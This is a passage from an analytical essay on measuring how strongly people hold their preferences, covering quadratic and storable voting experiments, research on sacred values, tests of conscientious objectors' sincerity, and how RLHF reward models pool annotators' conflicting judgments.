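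They measured welfare by adding up the ratings of everyone whose candidate won. In the College, minority wins raised this total 86% to 96% of the time. In General Studies, the two sides of the close races cared about equally, so the extra vote mainly changed who happened to win. Minority wins there raised the total at most 72% of the time, and with the choices people actually reported, the effect was slightly negative on average. The extra vote did the most good where one side cared more than the other.

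### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both voting schemes on public policy. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants considered four measures that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot:

- allowing bilingual classes in public schools
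- making police check immigration status after an infraction and report undocumented immigrants
- making teachers wait five years for tenure instead of two
- requiring a public vote on infrastructure projects that cost more than $2 billion

All participants first voted for or against each of four measures, or abstained, and then divided 100 points among the measures according to how important they were. Casella and Sanchez randomly gave about half of the participants one bonus vote to add to a measure of their choice, which is a simple form of storable votes.

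The other half used a simplified quadratic scheme. They could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2. Someone who cast a single vote worth 2 had twice as much influence on that measure as someone who voted on all four, but half as much in total. To make the votes matter, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organization supporting each measure that passed.

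Excluding people who failed an attention check or gave unusable answers left 306 participants in the storable-votes group and 313 in the quadratic group. In both groups, all four measures had the same result as under majority rule. The result on the immigration measure came closest to changing. The measure lost by 136 to 130 in the quadratic group's ordinary vote, and by 124.6 to 124.4 under the quadratic scheme.

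Casella and Sanchez then simulated 10,000 electorates from each group, drawing people at random as in the Columbia study. They repeated this under four assumptions: people voted as they actually had, followed a statistical model of those votes, voted according to the theory, or did so half the time and otherwise chose at random. On average across the four, a minority won at least one measure in 35% of simulations with storable votes and 30% with quadratic voting.

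Average welfare also rose, but the differences were not statistically significant. Casella and Sanchez measured welfare by the points people had assigned to the measures on which their side won. On their scale, 0 is the result expected from coin tosses and 100 is the result if the side with more points always won. Storable votes scored 85, compared with 71 for majority rule in the same group. Quadratic voting scored 98, compared with 94 for majority rule in its group, where there was little room for improvement.

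Many minority wins reduced welfare, which the averages don't show. In simulations that used people's actual votes, a minority won something in 35% of runs under each scheme. Welfare was lower than under majority rule in 28% of those runs with storable votes and 36% with quadratic voting. If everyone had voted according to the theory, the figures would have been 2% and 14%.

A few people caused much of the trouble with storable votes. In the group that used them, supporters of the immigration measure gave it more points in total than its opponents did, but opponents cast more bonus votes on it. Of the 23 people who ranked the measure first but put their bonus vote elsewhere, 16 were supporters. Of the 20 who put their bonus vote on it without ranking it first, 14 were opponents. Casella and Sanchez suspect that this was chance, but in a close vote, chance on that scale can defeat the side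 that cares more.

### Why a concentrated vote is hard to read

In the quadratic group, 40% of participants put everything on a single measure. According to the theory, only 24% should have done so, given the points they had assigned. At least two-fifths of those who put everything on one measure therefore departed from the theory.

This doesn't mean they were lying, since by the scheme's own logic most of them gave up more influence than they gained. Casella and Sanchez describe a bias toward fewer, heavier votes. Their statistical model suggests that people tended to put everything on their top measure once it mattered about a third more to them than the next one. When Casella and Sanchez fitted the same model to the recommended votes, the top measure had to matter more than twice as much as the next one. Some participants may have found a heavy vote appealing, or found one choice easier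 than four.

The points are also an imperfect measure of real intensity, because participants earned nothing for assigning them accurately and might have divided them casually but thought harder about the vote.

Someone who sees only the ballots therefore cannot tell whether a voter who put everything on one issue is sincere, confused or pretending. If the designer discounts such ballots, sincere voters lose influence because their ballots look like the others. Taking them all at face value means that some people will win on issues they cared about less than their votes implied.

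Casella and Sanchez also used the votes people had actually cast to simulate a milder remedy, in which everyone casts one ordinary vote on each measure in addition to their quadratic votes. The ordinary votes make it harder for a group to win by concentrating its quadratic votes.

| Share of all simulations | Quadratic votes only | Quadratic plus ordinary votes |
|---|---|---|
| A minority won at least one measure | 35% | 22% |
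| A minority won and total welfare fell | 13% | 4% |
| A minority won and total welfare did not fall | 22% | 18% |

The ordinary votes prevented about 70% of the harmful cases and less than a fifth of the others. They worked well as an anti-stubbornness rule because they mostly stopped minorities that had won narrowly and without much extra intensity. However, the result comes from one group of 313 people, who had chosen their quadratic votes without knowing they would also get ordinary ones.

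Voters' habit of concentrating their credits also affects how large a sincere minority must be to win. In the earlier calculation, a single-issue minority needed 33% of voters to win one of four issues if everyone else spread their credits evenly. If 40% of its opponents instead put all their credits on one issue chosen at random, the minority needs only 29%, because most of those credits go to other issues. If that 40% all choose the minority's issue, it needs 41%. The risk of opponents concentrating on the minority's issue is greater when the issue is controversial. In the survey, 45 of the 124 all-in votes went to the immigration measure.

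### Do credits predict what people do?

Another way to test reported intensity is to see whether it predicts action. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten asked 3,551 American adults about ten issues in October 2018, including gun control, abortion and a wall on the Mexican border. They randomly assigned each person to one of three surveys. In the first, people said whether they favored or opposed each policy and how strongly (a great deal, moderately or a little). In the second, they also said how important each issue was to them personally. In the third, they received 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the ten policies under the quadratic rule.

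Afterwards, each participant had a small chance of winning $100 and could promise part of the prize to a group on either side of the gun or immigration debate. Four months later, 1,569 of them answered a second survey, in which they could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also reduce a gift to another participant after learning that this person had supported looser gun laws and more open immigration, a combination few people in the sample shared.

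Cavaillé and colleagues compared the behavior of people at opposite ends of each survey's scale. A wider gap in behavior meant that the survey better separated those who cared enough to act from those who did not. The table shows how much wider each gap was than the plain survey's, in standard deviations of the behavior, with standard errors in brackets.

| Behavior | Credits | Added importance question |
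|---|---|---|
| Donation on guns | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.10) |
| Donation on immigration | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.10) |
| Letter on abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Letter on the minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| Dollars taken from the gift | 0.46 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.33) |
| Share taken from the gift | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.33) |

For guns, 0.59 standard deviations is about $20 of a $100 prize. The advantage of credits was about $11 for immigration, about 60 characters of text (roughly a dozen words) for abortion, and practically nothing for the minimum wage.

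Credits clearly beat the importance question only for the gun donation. The differences in the second round were too uncertain to show which was better. A single extra question without a credit budget may therefore provide much of the benefit. Six percent of people dropped out of the credit survey, compared with 1% in the other two.

Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that party loyalty may explain why credits helped even though nobody had anything to gain by exaggerating. A Democrat may report strong support for abortion rights because that is what Democrats are supposed to think, and a plain survey requires no trade-off for doing so. With 100 credits, the same person has to give up votes on other issues. That makes credits useful against a mild form of feigned intensity, but it doesn't show how they would perform against people who could change a law, or an AI's goal, by pretending.

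The stakes were also small. Only 40 participants won the $100 prize, so promising $50 of it cost the average person about 50 cents. The researchers learned too late that their funding rules forbade political spending, so they made no donations and gave the winners the full $100. Participants did not know this when they chose.

Cavaillé and colleagues leave open whether quadratic pricing matters or a fixed budget alone would be enough. If charging one credit per vote revealed intensity just as well, a designer would need another reason to use quadratic pricing, since it makes winning harder for small single-issue groups. One reason could be to limit the gains from adopted intensity. None of the experiments tested whether it does, because none followed a group that could win more by hardening its members' views.

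### Can people imagine an exception?

A budget of credits treats caring as a matter of degree. People with a sacred value, which psychologists also call a protected value, reject this because they say the value may not be traded for money or other ordinary goods. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) point out that a person who gives something infinite value outweighs everybody else in any average. They accept that negotiators often fake such values, but think many people who express them mean what they say.

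In their first experiment, 50 students judged 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or using lead pipes in a new water system. On average, the students called 57% of these actions unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that might justify each one. The students found an example for just over half of the actions they had ruled out, but only about a quarter of those examples changed their answer. Overall, they changed their answer for about one in ten of the actions they had ruled out.

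People still gave absolute answers when the questionnaire offered better options. In a second experiment, 50 people could say that an action was generally wrong but allowed exceptions, or that exceptions existed only in theory. In 38% of their answers, they said they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable.

A later experiment with 63 people included a comparison group. When people had to look for exceptions to half of the actions, the share of those actions they ruled out absolutely fell from 48% to 34%. The share hardly changed for the other half of the actions.

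Many of the exceptions were exchanges of like for like, such as losing some species to save more. When people found an exception to an absolute answer, they kept the answer anyway about half the time. They may have thought the exception too unlikely to matter, or they may have been inconsistent.

A value that yields to a counterexample can still be sincere. Someone might believe that no benefit would justify clearing a rainforest without having considered a cure for malaria. An AI that extrapolated people's volitions would consider it for them, so it would probably find fewer absolute values than a survey does. These experiments give only a rough idea of how many fewer, because participants spent minutes on the questions rather than years and looked for reasons to give way but not for reasons to stand firm.

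The values were also less absolute when the harm was smaller or less likely. Baron and Leshner take this as a sign that people who say "never" have a violation of a certain size in mind. How much people with sacred values care about quantity seems to depend on how the question is worded, and in some study designs they respond to numbers more than other people do. For a designer, this means that someone who refuses to allow any AI imitation of the dead might not object to a one-second recording in a museum, even if they have never stated this exception.

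### When a better offer makes people angrier

Most of Baron and Leshner's participants were students with no personal stake in rainforests or lead pipes. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of people with a lot at stake: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

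All the participants opposed the compromises, but not all for the same reason. Some, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, said that no benefit to their people, however large, could justify giving way. They made up 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return, and around 80% of the refugees on the right to return.

Each participant then judged one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic deal asked the students to accept the loss of Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem. A second version added $1,000 a year for every Palestinian family for ten years. In the third version, Israel would instead formally give up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

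The money made non-absolutist students less hostile to the deal, but it made absolutist students angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The settlers showed the same pattern, including when the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash. Absolutist refugees also reacted worse when a benefit was added to the deal.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half. Among the settlers, the odds of strong support for a violent response fell by three-quarters. Among the refugees, the odds of feeling joy at a suicide attack fell by about half. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so a better prospect of peace apparently does not explain their effect.

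A hard bargainer should become more agreeable as the offer improves, but the absolutists became less agreeable, which suggests that they were not holding out for more. An AI could try to test sincerity this way, by making a generous offer and seeing who takes offense. But the survey compared the average reactions of groups and did not classify individuals, and anyone who knew about the test could fake offense.

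Ginges and colleagues conclude that trying to settle such disputes by changing what each side stands to gain or lose can backfire. They varied only the gains, so the conclusion about losses is an extrapolation. If it holds, rules that penalize inflexibility have a serious problem. Someone feigning an absolute commitment would respond as intended, but a sincere absolutist might accept the penalty and grow more hostile, leaving the community worse off and no closer to an agreement.

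All the deals were hypothetical, and the people who judged them had no power to accept or reject them. Scott Atran, an anthropologist on the team, reports in a 2018 piece published by the Library of Social Science that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. This extends the finding to other conflicts, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same researchers.

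Some leaders seemed to think similarly. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that if Israel apologized for 1948, the two sides could discuss the right of return. *Reframing Sacred Values* draws on interviews with leaders and surveys of three groups in the conflict, and suggests several ways to get past such barriers by presenting the issue differently.

Both sets of experiments, which had different participants, suggest that people with sacred values will sometimes accept an exchange of one such value for another. A bargaining model that counts only the land, money or machine time each side receives would assign no value to an apology. An AI that looked only for material trades could therefore miss an agreement that absolutists would tolerate.

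### Asking believers to spend credits

None of these experiments gave credits to people known to hold a sacred value. Whether such people would object to credits depends partly on why they object to money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that trade-offs between sacred values and money provoked moral outrage and efforts at moral cleansing. According to *What's bad is easy*, people typically treat a trade-off as taboo when asked to express a value such as freedom in a fundamentally unfamiliar metric, such as dollars.

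Credits are also unfamiliar, and spending 80 of them on a holy day may feel like putting a price on it. But credits buy nothing outside the vote, and casting many votes for a cause is a familiar way to support it. A congregation might see spending credits as closer to a sacrifice, such as fasting, than to a purchase. A designer could test this by describing the same ballot to believers in different words.

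People's reactions should also depend on whether they give something up to protect a sacred value or accept something in return for abandoning it. In the earlier bargain, the devout community gave up its say over the power line to keep its day of rest. It surrendered nothing sacred, so the results from Israel and the Palestinian territories give no particular reason to expect outrage. If the town offered the community concessions on the power line in return for working on its holy day, the offer would resemble the deals that made absolutists angrier.

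Quadratic voting with money can produce a similar situation. A community that loses its holy day still receives its share of the fees, and an absolutist might see that as an insult. Voting with credits avoids this because nobody receives anything for losing.

Baron and Leshner's results are more encouraging about believers who have to divide their credits among several sacred matters. They asked 52 people to imagine being a president who had to choose between cuts to programs, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights laws. When both programs involved sacred values, people said in about two-thirds of cases that neither cut would be morally wrong if it spared the other program. They gave one program priority over the other about as often as they did when the programs were ordinary. But in 23% of these conflicts they said such choices can always be avoided, roughly twice the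 rate for ordinary programs. Someone who believes this may spread credits evenly or leave the ballot blank.

The abortion question in the survey by Cavaillé and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Many Americans treat abortion as a matter of absolute principle, and the credits respondents spent on the issue predicted letters about it better than the plain survey did. But the researchers did not ask who held the issue sacred, and the answers had no effect on the law. None of the experiments asked people to choose values for an AI to act on. Someone who holds an issue sacred might spend credits on it in an online survey but refuse to do so when the result could bind their grandchildren.

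Refusals to spend credits could decide the outcome of a quadratic vote. Suppose a devout community makes up 30% of voters and needs to win one of ten issues. Everyone else opposes the community on that issue but spreads their credits evenly across all ten. The community wins if all its members put all their credits on that issue. It loses if more than about a quarter of them refuse to spend any, and the tally doesn't distinguish their refusal from indifference.

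## How states and religious groups have tested sincere conviction

Governments that draft soldiers have spent more than a century sorting sincere refusals from feigned ones, with far more at stake than credits in a survey. Conscientious objectors, whose conscience forbids fighting, need an exemption that many other people also want. States have used two methods to tell them apart. One is a hearing, where officials question the applicant and judge whether the conviction is real. The other is to make objectors do civilian work for longer than soldiers serve, and to assume that anyone willing to do it is sincere.

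### What officials may ask

American law on judging sincerity draws heavily on a fraud case, *United States v. Ballard* (1944). Guy Ballard and his family raised money by mail for their "I Am" movement, claiming to be divine messengers who could cure incurable diseases. The trial judge told jurors to ignore whether Jesus had dictated some of the movement's texts and to decide only whether the defendants honestly believed he had. The US Supreme Court agreed that juries may not judge whether a religious belief is true, since believers of any faith might then go to jail because jurors found their miracles incredible.

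Justice Robert Jackson thought this gave jurors an impossible task. The best proof that someone lied about an event is usually that it never happened, and the jury could not consider that. He also expected unbelievers to be "almost certain not to believe" a believer on trial. Although he thought the movement's teachings were humbug, he would have dismissed the charges.

The US Supreme Court applied the same distinction to the draft in *United States v. Seeger* (1965). Congress had exempted people who opposed war because of their "religious training and belief", which it defined as belief in a relation to a Supreme Being. Seeger left open whether God existed and professed a faith in goodness for its own sake. Officials accepted that he was sincere but denied him the exemption. The Court sided with him, ruling that a belief qualifies if it fills the same place in a person's life as belief in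 God does for an orthodox believer. Officials may not reject a belief because they find it false or incomprehensible, but they must always decide whether the applicant truly holds it.

Earlier laws had avoided this question by basing exemptions on membership. In 1864 Congress exempted members of denominations that forbade them to bear arms, and in 1917 it exempted members of "well-recognized" pacifist sects. Membership is easy to check, but the rule excluded sincere pacifists whose churches accepted war. Congress dropped the membership requirement in 1940.

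### Refusing people whom everyone believed

In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against two men who objected to fighting in Vietnam but not to all wars. Gillette, who had been called up, was willing to defend his country or join a United Nations peacekeeping force. Louis Negre, a devout Catholic, believed that his faith required him to tell just wars from unjust ones. He completed his infantry training, decided that the Vietnam War was unjust and asked for a discharge. Nobody questioned either man's sincerity, but Congress had exempted only people who opposed "war in any form".

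The Court reasoned that an objection to one war can rest on almost anything, from the choice of weapons to the character of an ally, and can disappear when events change, so officials would struggle to treat such claims consistently. Congress could therefore decide that only people who objected to all war had a claim "distinct enough and intense enough" for special treatment.

This is the reverse of an anti-stubbornness rule. The law rewarded only unconditional convictions, as if inflexibility proved intensity. Negre may have cared as much about staying out of Vietnam as any pacifist did. West Germany had a similar rule, which the federal government explained in a report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1985). A man qualified only if his conscience forbade him to kill anyone, without exception. Objections that depended on the division of Germany or the danger of nuclear weapons did not count.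 Such rules give people with conditional convictions a reason to claim unconditional ones, or to talk themselves into them.

The American justices also worried that hearings on objections to particular wars might favor some applicants over others with the same complaint. Applicants who were more articulate, better educated or better advised might be more likely to win, as might those whose beliefs looked more like conventional religion. The justices gave no figures to support this prediction, but the danger exists at any hearing where applicants have to explain themselves.

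Muhammad Ali was famous and articulate, but an appeal board still wrongly refused his claim to be a conscientious objector. The officer who heard the claim had found him sincere, but the Justice Department advised the board to refuse it, and the board gave no reason for doing so. In 1971 the US Supreme Court, in *Clay, aka Ali v. United States*, overturned his conviction for refusing to serve. By then the government no longer disputed his sincerity. The Court repeated that officials must judge the individual rather than rely on their own interpretation of his sect's teachings.

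### Germany replaces the hearing with a longer term

West Germany's constitution protects men who refuse armed service for reasons of conscience. Article 12a, which Bernhard (2016) quotes in *Kriegsdienstverweigerung und Zivildienst*, allows the state to require substitute service, but that service may not last longer than military service.

For decades, committees questioned applicants in person. About 6,000 men applied in 1967, and about 41,000 in 1976. LTO's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung*, an article on a legal news site, reports that there were too few staff for thorough hearings, which took about an hour plus preparation, and that many rejected men sued.

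In 1977 a West German law, known as the "postcard law", let men refuse military service by giving written notice, without a hearing. The historian Patrick Bernhard recounts that the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in April 1978.

| Year | Applications | What most applicants faced |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 41,000 | Hearing |
| 1977 | 69,969 | Written notice for part of the year |
| 1978 | 39,698 | Hearing |
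| 1982 | 59,776 | Hearing, then 16 months of civilian service |
| 1983 | 68,334 | The same, with a longer term announced for later applicants |
| 1984 | 43,875 | Written application, then 20 months of civilian service |

The jump in 1977 suggests that hearings had kept many people from applying. Those people were not necessarily lying about their beliefs, because a shy believer might dread an hour of questioning as much as a liar would. Some men probably also applied early while the easier rule lasted, which would have lowered the 1978 figure.

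Slow hearings also attracted pretenders. At the start of 1984, about 101,000 applications were still waiting for a final decision. The West German government saw a risk that men would apply just to finish their studies before serving, often hoping to escape service altogether.

Under a new system that took effect that January, most applicants no longer had a hearing. Instead, they sent a civilian office a résumé, a detailed personal statement and a certificate of good conduct. In return, civilian service rose from 16 months to 20, a third longer than the 15 months of basic military service. The government described the longer term as a test of conscience, since a written statement alone could not prove an applicant's sincerity. Soldiers, former soldiers and men who had already received call-up papers still had to face a committee.

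Officials followed this logic closely. A theology student already exempt from military service could win recognition as an objector only if he agreed to do the civilian service, because otherwise his claim would have required no sacrifice. The government also stopped approving new office jobs for objectors, since a comfortable desk job would have been a weaker test. Administrative work fell from 11.9% of civilian posts in early 1982 to 4.3% in mid-1985.

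Four states and 196 opposition members of parliament argued that the longer term violated Article 12a. The Constitutional Court ruled against them on April 24, 1985, because military duty could by law total up to 24 months including reserve exercises, more than the 20 months required of objectors. Two judges rejected this reading of the constitution and wanted parliament to amend it. But they accepted that serving a third longer could be evidence of a genuine decision of conscience and did not ask too much of objectors. Germany suspended conscription in 2011, but it would return automatically if the country had to defend itself (Groh 2025, *Eben noch schnell den Kriegsdienst verweigern?*).

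### How many mistakes did each method make?

Nobody can count the mistakes directly, because no independent record exists of what the applicants believed. But the two methods had very different approval rates. In 1982, committees approved 48% of the applications they decided, and appeal panels approved 40%. Under the written procedure, the civilian office approved 96% of the applications it approved or rejected. Up to June 1985, it rejected 90 people for giving the wrong kind of reason and 1,657 for incomplete paperwork. It doubted the credibility of only 16 applicants out of about 47,000, most of them men who had recently shown a special interest in joining the army.

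Of every 100 men whose cases the committees decided in 1982, 48 won immediately. If the other 52 had all appealed and succeeded at the usual rate, about 21 more would have won, leaving 31 without an exemption unless they went to court. Under the new system the office turned almost nobody down, but 14% fewer men applied in the first half of 1985 than in the first half of 1982. If the missing applicants were all pretenders deterred by the longer term, then by this rough calculation the new system still exempted about 17 men per 100 earlier applicants whom the hearings would have rejected. Either the hearings had been rejecting sincere men or the longer term was failing to deter some pretenders, and probably both were true to some extent.

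The longer term may have deterred more than 14 in 100, because the government believed that applications were rising for unrelated reasons. The figures for 1983 and 1984 are even harder to interpret, because objectors' associations urged people to apply by June 30, 1983, to secure the shorter term. Some parents even applied for their infant sons. Sincere objectors had as much reason to hurry as anyone else.

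In the hearings that remained, committees approved 61% of applications in 1984, up from 50% the year before. The West German government thought the rate rose partly because many applicants now faced 20 months of service, which made them more believable.

The written procedure does not seem to have favored people who wrote well, though critics had feared it would. Of the applications that the office rejected as incomplete, 93% included none of the required documents even after two reminders. But an easy written test does little to stop a pretender who knows what to write. An applicant who said he found civilian work more useful than soldiering would fail, but he would pass and have to serve 20 months if he copied out a pacifist's reasons instead.

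Long delays may have driven away sincere applicants as well as pretenders. The peace group DFG-VK Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, in *Kriegsdienstverweigerung und Zivildienst in Westdeutschland nach 1945*, reports that applicants in the early years were mostly religious and often waited two or three years to be recognized as conscientious objectors. Nearly a fifth had withdrawn their applications by 1968.

### How much longer is too long?

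Frédéric Foin, a recognized conscientious objector, began work in a French nature reserve in December 1988. Objectors had to serve 24 months, twice as long as soldiers. He left after exactly a year to protest the difference. The first court to hear his defense gave him a suspended prison sentence for desertion and ordered the withdrawal of his objector status. An appeal court quashed that judgment but convicted him again.

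Foin complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which decided *Frédéric Foin v. France* in 1999. France replied that it did not examine anyone's conscience, so a longer term of service was the only way to check that objectors were serious. It added that objectors had easier conditions than soldiers, with a wide choice of posts and better pay. Foin's lawyer pointed out that people who chose other kinds of civilian service, which lasted no more than 16 months, did not have to prove their sincerity.

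The committee found that France had discriminated against Foin because of his conscience. It said that the nature of the work or a need for special training might justify a longer term, but that testing sincerity did not justify a term twice as long. In 1990, in *Järvinen v. Finland*, it had accepted 16 months of civilian service in place of 8 months of military service because Finland had no other check on sincerity. The Foin decision did not settle whether civilian service a third longer than military service, as in Germany, would be acceptable.

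Three members dissented. They thought that panels that examine people's beliefs intrude on privacy and conscience, and that a somewhat longer term of service was a reasonable alternative, provided it was not so long that real objectors gave up and joined the army. They would probably have found a double term excessive if its only purpose had been to screen applicants, but they sided with France because soldiers' service was harder and more dangerous.

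Like any test that relies on hardship, a longer term of civilian service fails if pretenders would put up with more of it than sincere objectors can. A student with no objection to war might accept six extra months to avoid military service, while a sincere objector with a family to support could manage only four. The test also fails for an objector who considers civilian service under a draft law part of the war effort, because someone who refuses it as a matter of conscience looks like someone who merely wants to avoid work.

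### Demands that communes made on their own members

Religious groups have also tested commitment by demanding sacrifices. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 American communes from the nineteenth century. A commune can collapse if too many members live off the work of others. Sosis and Bressler counted the rituals and restrictions each commune imposed, such as giving up certain foods, possessions or contact with outsiders, and compared these demands with how long the commune survived.

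Religious communes lasted longer when they demanded more of their members, but secular communes did not. If these demands worked only by driving out the half-hearted, they should have helped both kinds. Perhaps a restriction holds people together only if they think it is sacred.

The study does not show how committed any one member was. A commune that was already close-knit could ask more of its members, and years of sacrifice may also have created some of the conviction that sacrifice was supposed to reveal.

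Past sacrifices are still useful evidence of sincerity, and they spare a designer from imposing new ones. The Court in *Seeger* noted that Seeger had given his spare time to a Quaker charity. Similarly, a devout community that has given up a day's income every week for generations was making that sacrifice before anyone offered it influence over an AI.

### An exemption as a settlement

A conscientious objector who wins an exemption controls only his own part in the war. Personal exemptions are an alternative to bargaining over a single policy for everyone, and they greatly reduce what someone can gain by faking conviction. A false claim to a personal exemption gets one person a day off, whereas false claims of devotion in a town vote might shut down AI services for every resident.

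An exemption can also protect a small group better than votes can. If the devout community has a secure right to its own observance, it doesn't have to use credits to defend it or give up its say over the power line. Germany's right to conscientious objection is especially secure. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union, in *Kriegsdienstverweigerung kein Grundrecht wie jedes andere auch*, explains that the core of the right cannot be weighed against the need for defense, even if the country's existence is in danger. The right covers refusing any activity directly connected with the use of weapons of war, in peacetime as well as in war.

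When one man is exempted, the army drafts another, and the justices in *Gillette* feared that people would grow bitter if the choice of whom to exempt looked arbitrary. Alternative service gives the public something in return, which is a reason to require it even if it doesn't test sincerity.

Many demands do not fit this kind of settlement. The devout community can have most of what it wants if an AI stops serving its members for a day, although some may feel that a day of rest requires the whole town to be quiet. A vegan can refuse to eat meat, but that does not save the animals that other people eat. The opponents of AI imitations could forbid imitations of themselves, but they could not stop strangers from having their own dead parents imitated. The people who want heretics punished would get nothing, except perhaps the right to punish members of their own group who agree to it.

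Exemptions also fail when a decision necessarily affects everyone. If an AI changes the climate, people who object must live with the change too. An exemption that is harmless when a few people use it may be unworkable when many do. An army, for example, can manage without a few thousand conscripts but not without most of them.

### If an AI could read sincerity

An AI that could tell directly whether a conviction was real would solve several of these problems. Applicants would not have to be articulate, and there would be no backlog to exploit. Much of the case for a longer term would disappear, because France and Germany both defended it as a substitute for examining people's consciences. An AI could also offer narrower exemptions than a draft board can. Negre asked to leave the army entirely although he objected to only one war, and the Court complained that neither man had explained why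 the exemption should be so broad. An AI that understood his objection in detail might find him duties he could accept.

Even a very accurate AI might mostly exempt pretenders if sincere objectors are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 sincerely object to something, everyone else claims to, and the AI judges each person correctly 98% of the time. It would exempt 980 sincere people and 1,980 pretenders. If a small burden kept nine-tenths of the pretenders from applying, only 198 would be exempted, and 83% of the exemptions would go to sincere people. So a modest burden could still help, as long as sincere objectors could bear it.

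A more accurate test of sincerity would not have helped Gillette or Negre, because everyone already believed they were sincere. Someone would still have to decide which sincere convictions deserve an exemption. A more accurate test also would not address adopted intensity, where a person comes to hold a real conviction, such as an objection to all war, because the rules favor it.

More accurate readings of people's beliefs would also be more intrusive. The dissenters in Foin's case were already uneasy about panels that questioned people about their beliefs, and an AI that inspected those beliefs directly would leave people even less privacy. People would also need some reason to trust the result. A rejected applicant could appeal against a committee's decision and point to evidence it had ignored, as many German applicants did. It would be harder to challenge an AI's reading that was treated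 as more reliable than the applicant's own account of their beliefs.

Since 1944, American courts have let juries decide whether a religious belief is sincere but not whether it is true. That rule would be the hardest to keep, because an AI that extrapolated people's volitions would have to decide which of their beliefs are mistaken. If the AI concluded that no god had commanded a day of rest, it might discount the wish of a sincere believer who kept the day only for that reason.

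## AI training and public funding platforms now in use

Developers already train chatbots on the pooled judgments of many people, and some online platforms distribute money according to pooled votes or donations. No AI yet runs a bargain among people's extrapolated values, but these existing systems all affect how much strong minority views count, whether or not anyone planned it.

### What a comparison records

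Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human annotators compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to give answers that score well.

Each choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much, so an annotator who finds an answer sacrilegious affects the score no more than one who dislikes its punctuation. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three questions. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 units, while the other gives slightly better answers to the remaining two questions, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training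 method that relies only on such choices can always find the model people like best.

Whitfill and Slocum also asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other in more than 25,000 pairs of answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Nobody paid, so an annotator could easily have inflated the figures. Whitfill and Slocum suggest putting everyone on one scale by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary.

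Dividing this way prevents anyone from gaining by multiplying every amount by ten. It also works much like a budget of quadratic credits. Over 100 comparisons, someone who cares about only one has about ten times as much weight on it as someone who cares equally about all of them and favors each side half the time. But Whitfill and Slocum aimed to serve a single developer's preferences, so they did not test how this affects a minority of annotators.

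### How pooling picks an answer

The reward model gives each answer a single score even when annotators disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the usual method ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's values.

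Suppose a mourner asks a chatbot to imitate a dead parent. The chatbot could do so at once, do so after a warning, or refuse. Of the annotators, 51% rank these answers in that order. Another 39% rank imitation after a warning first, refusal second, and immediate imitation last. The remaining 10% oppose all AI imitations of the dead and rank refusal first, imitation after a warning second, and immediate imitation last.

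People prefer the warning to immediate imitation 49% of the time and to refusal 90% of the time, so its Borda count is 69.5%. Immediate imitation gets 51% and refusal 29.5%, so the warning wins even though a majority prefers immediate imitation to it. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favoring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. They also say that many developers first replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The best answer is then the one that wins the most pairs, which here is immediate imitation.

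Now suppose the 10% regard the imitation as a desecration and everyone else hardly cares. None of these numbers change.

The majority can also manipulate a Borda count. If most of the 51% (40 percentage points) pretend to prefer refusal to the warning, those two answers each score 49.5% and immediate imitation wins. The result also depends on which alternatives are in the pool. If it contained 50 almost identical versions of immediate imitation instead of one, immediate imitation would win without anybody changing their mind.

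The harder a developer pushes a model toward high scores, the less of a minority's view survives. Suppose there are only two answers, 30% of annotators prefer the second, and the model gives each half the time before this training. Under the standard formula, the trained model gives the second answer 30% of the time at a training strength of 1, but only 1.4% of the time at a strength of 5. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that with no limit on the strength, the model always gives the majority's answer, however small the majority.

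### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues propose giving each answer in proportion to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise comparisons don't determine these shares exactly, but they set upper limits. If 90% of people prefer one particular answer to refusal, at most 10% can have refusal as their favorite. The method finds the tightest such limit for each answer and gives each answer in proportion to its limit.

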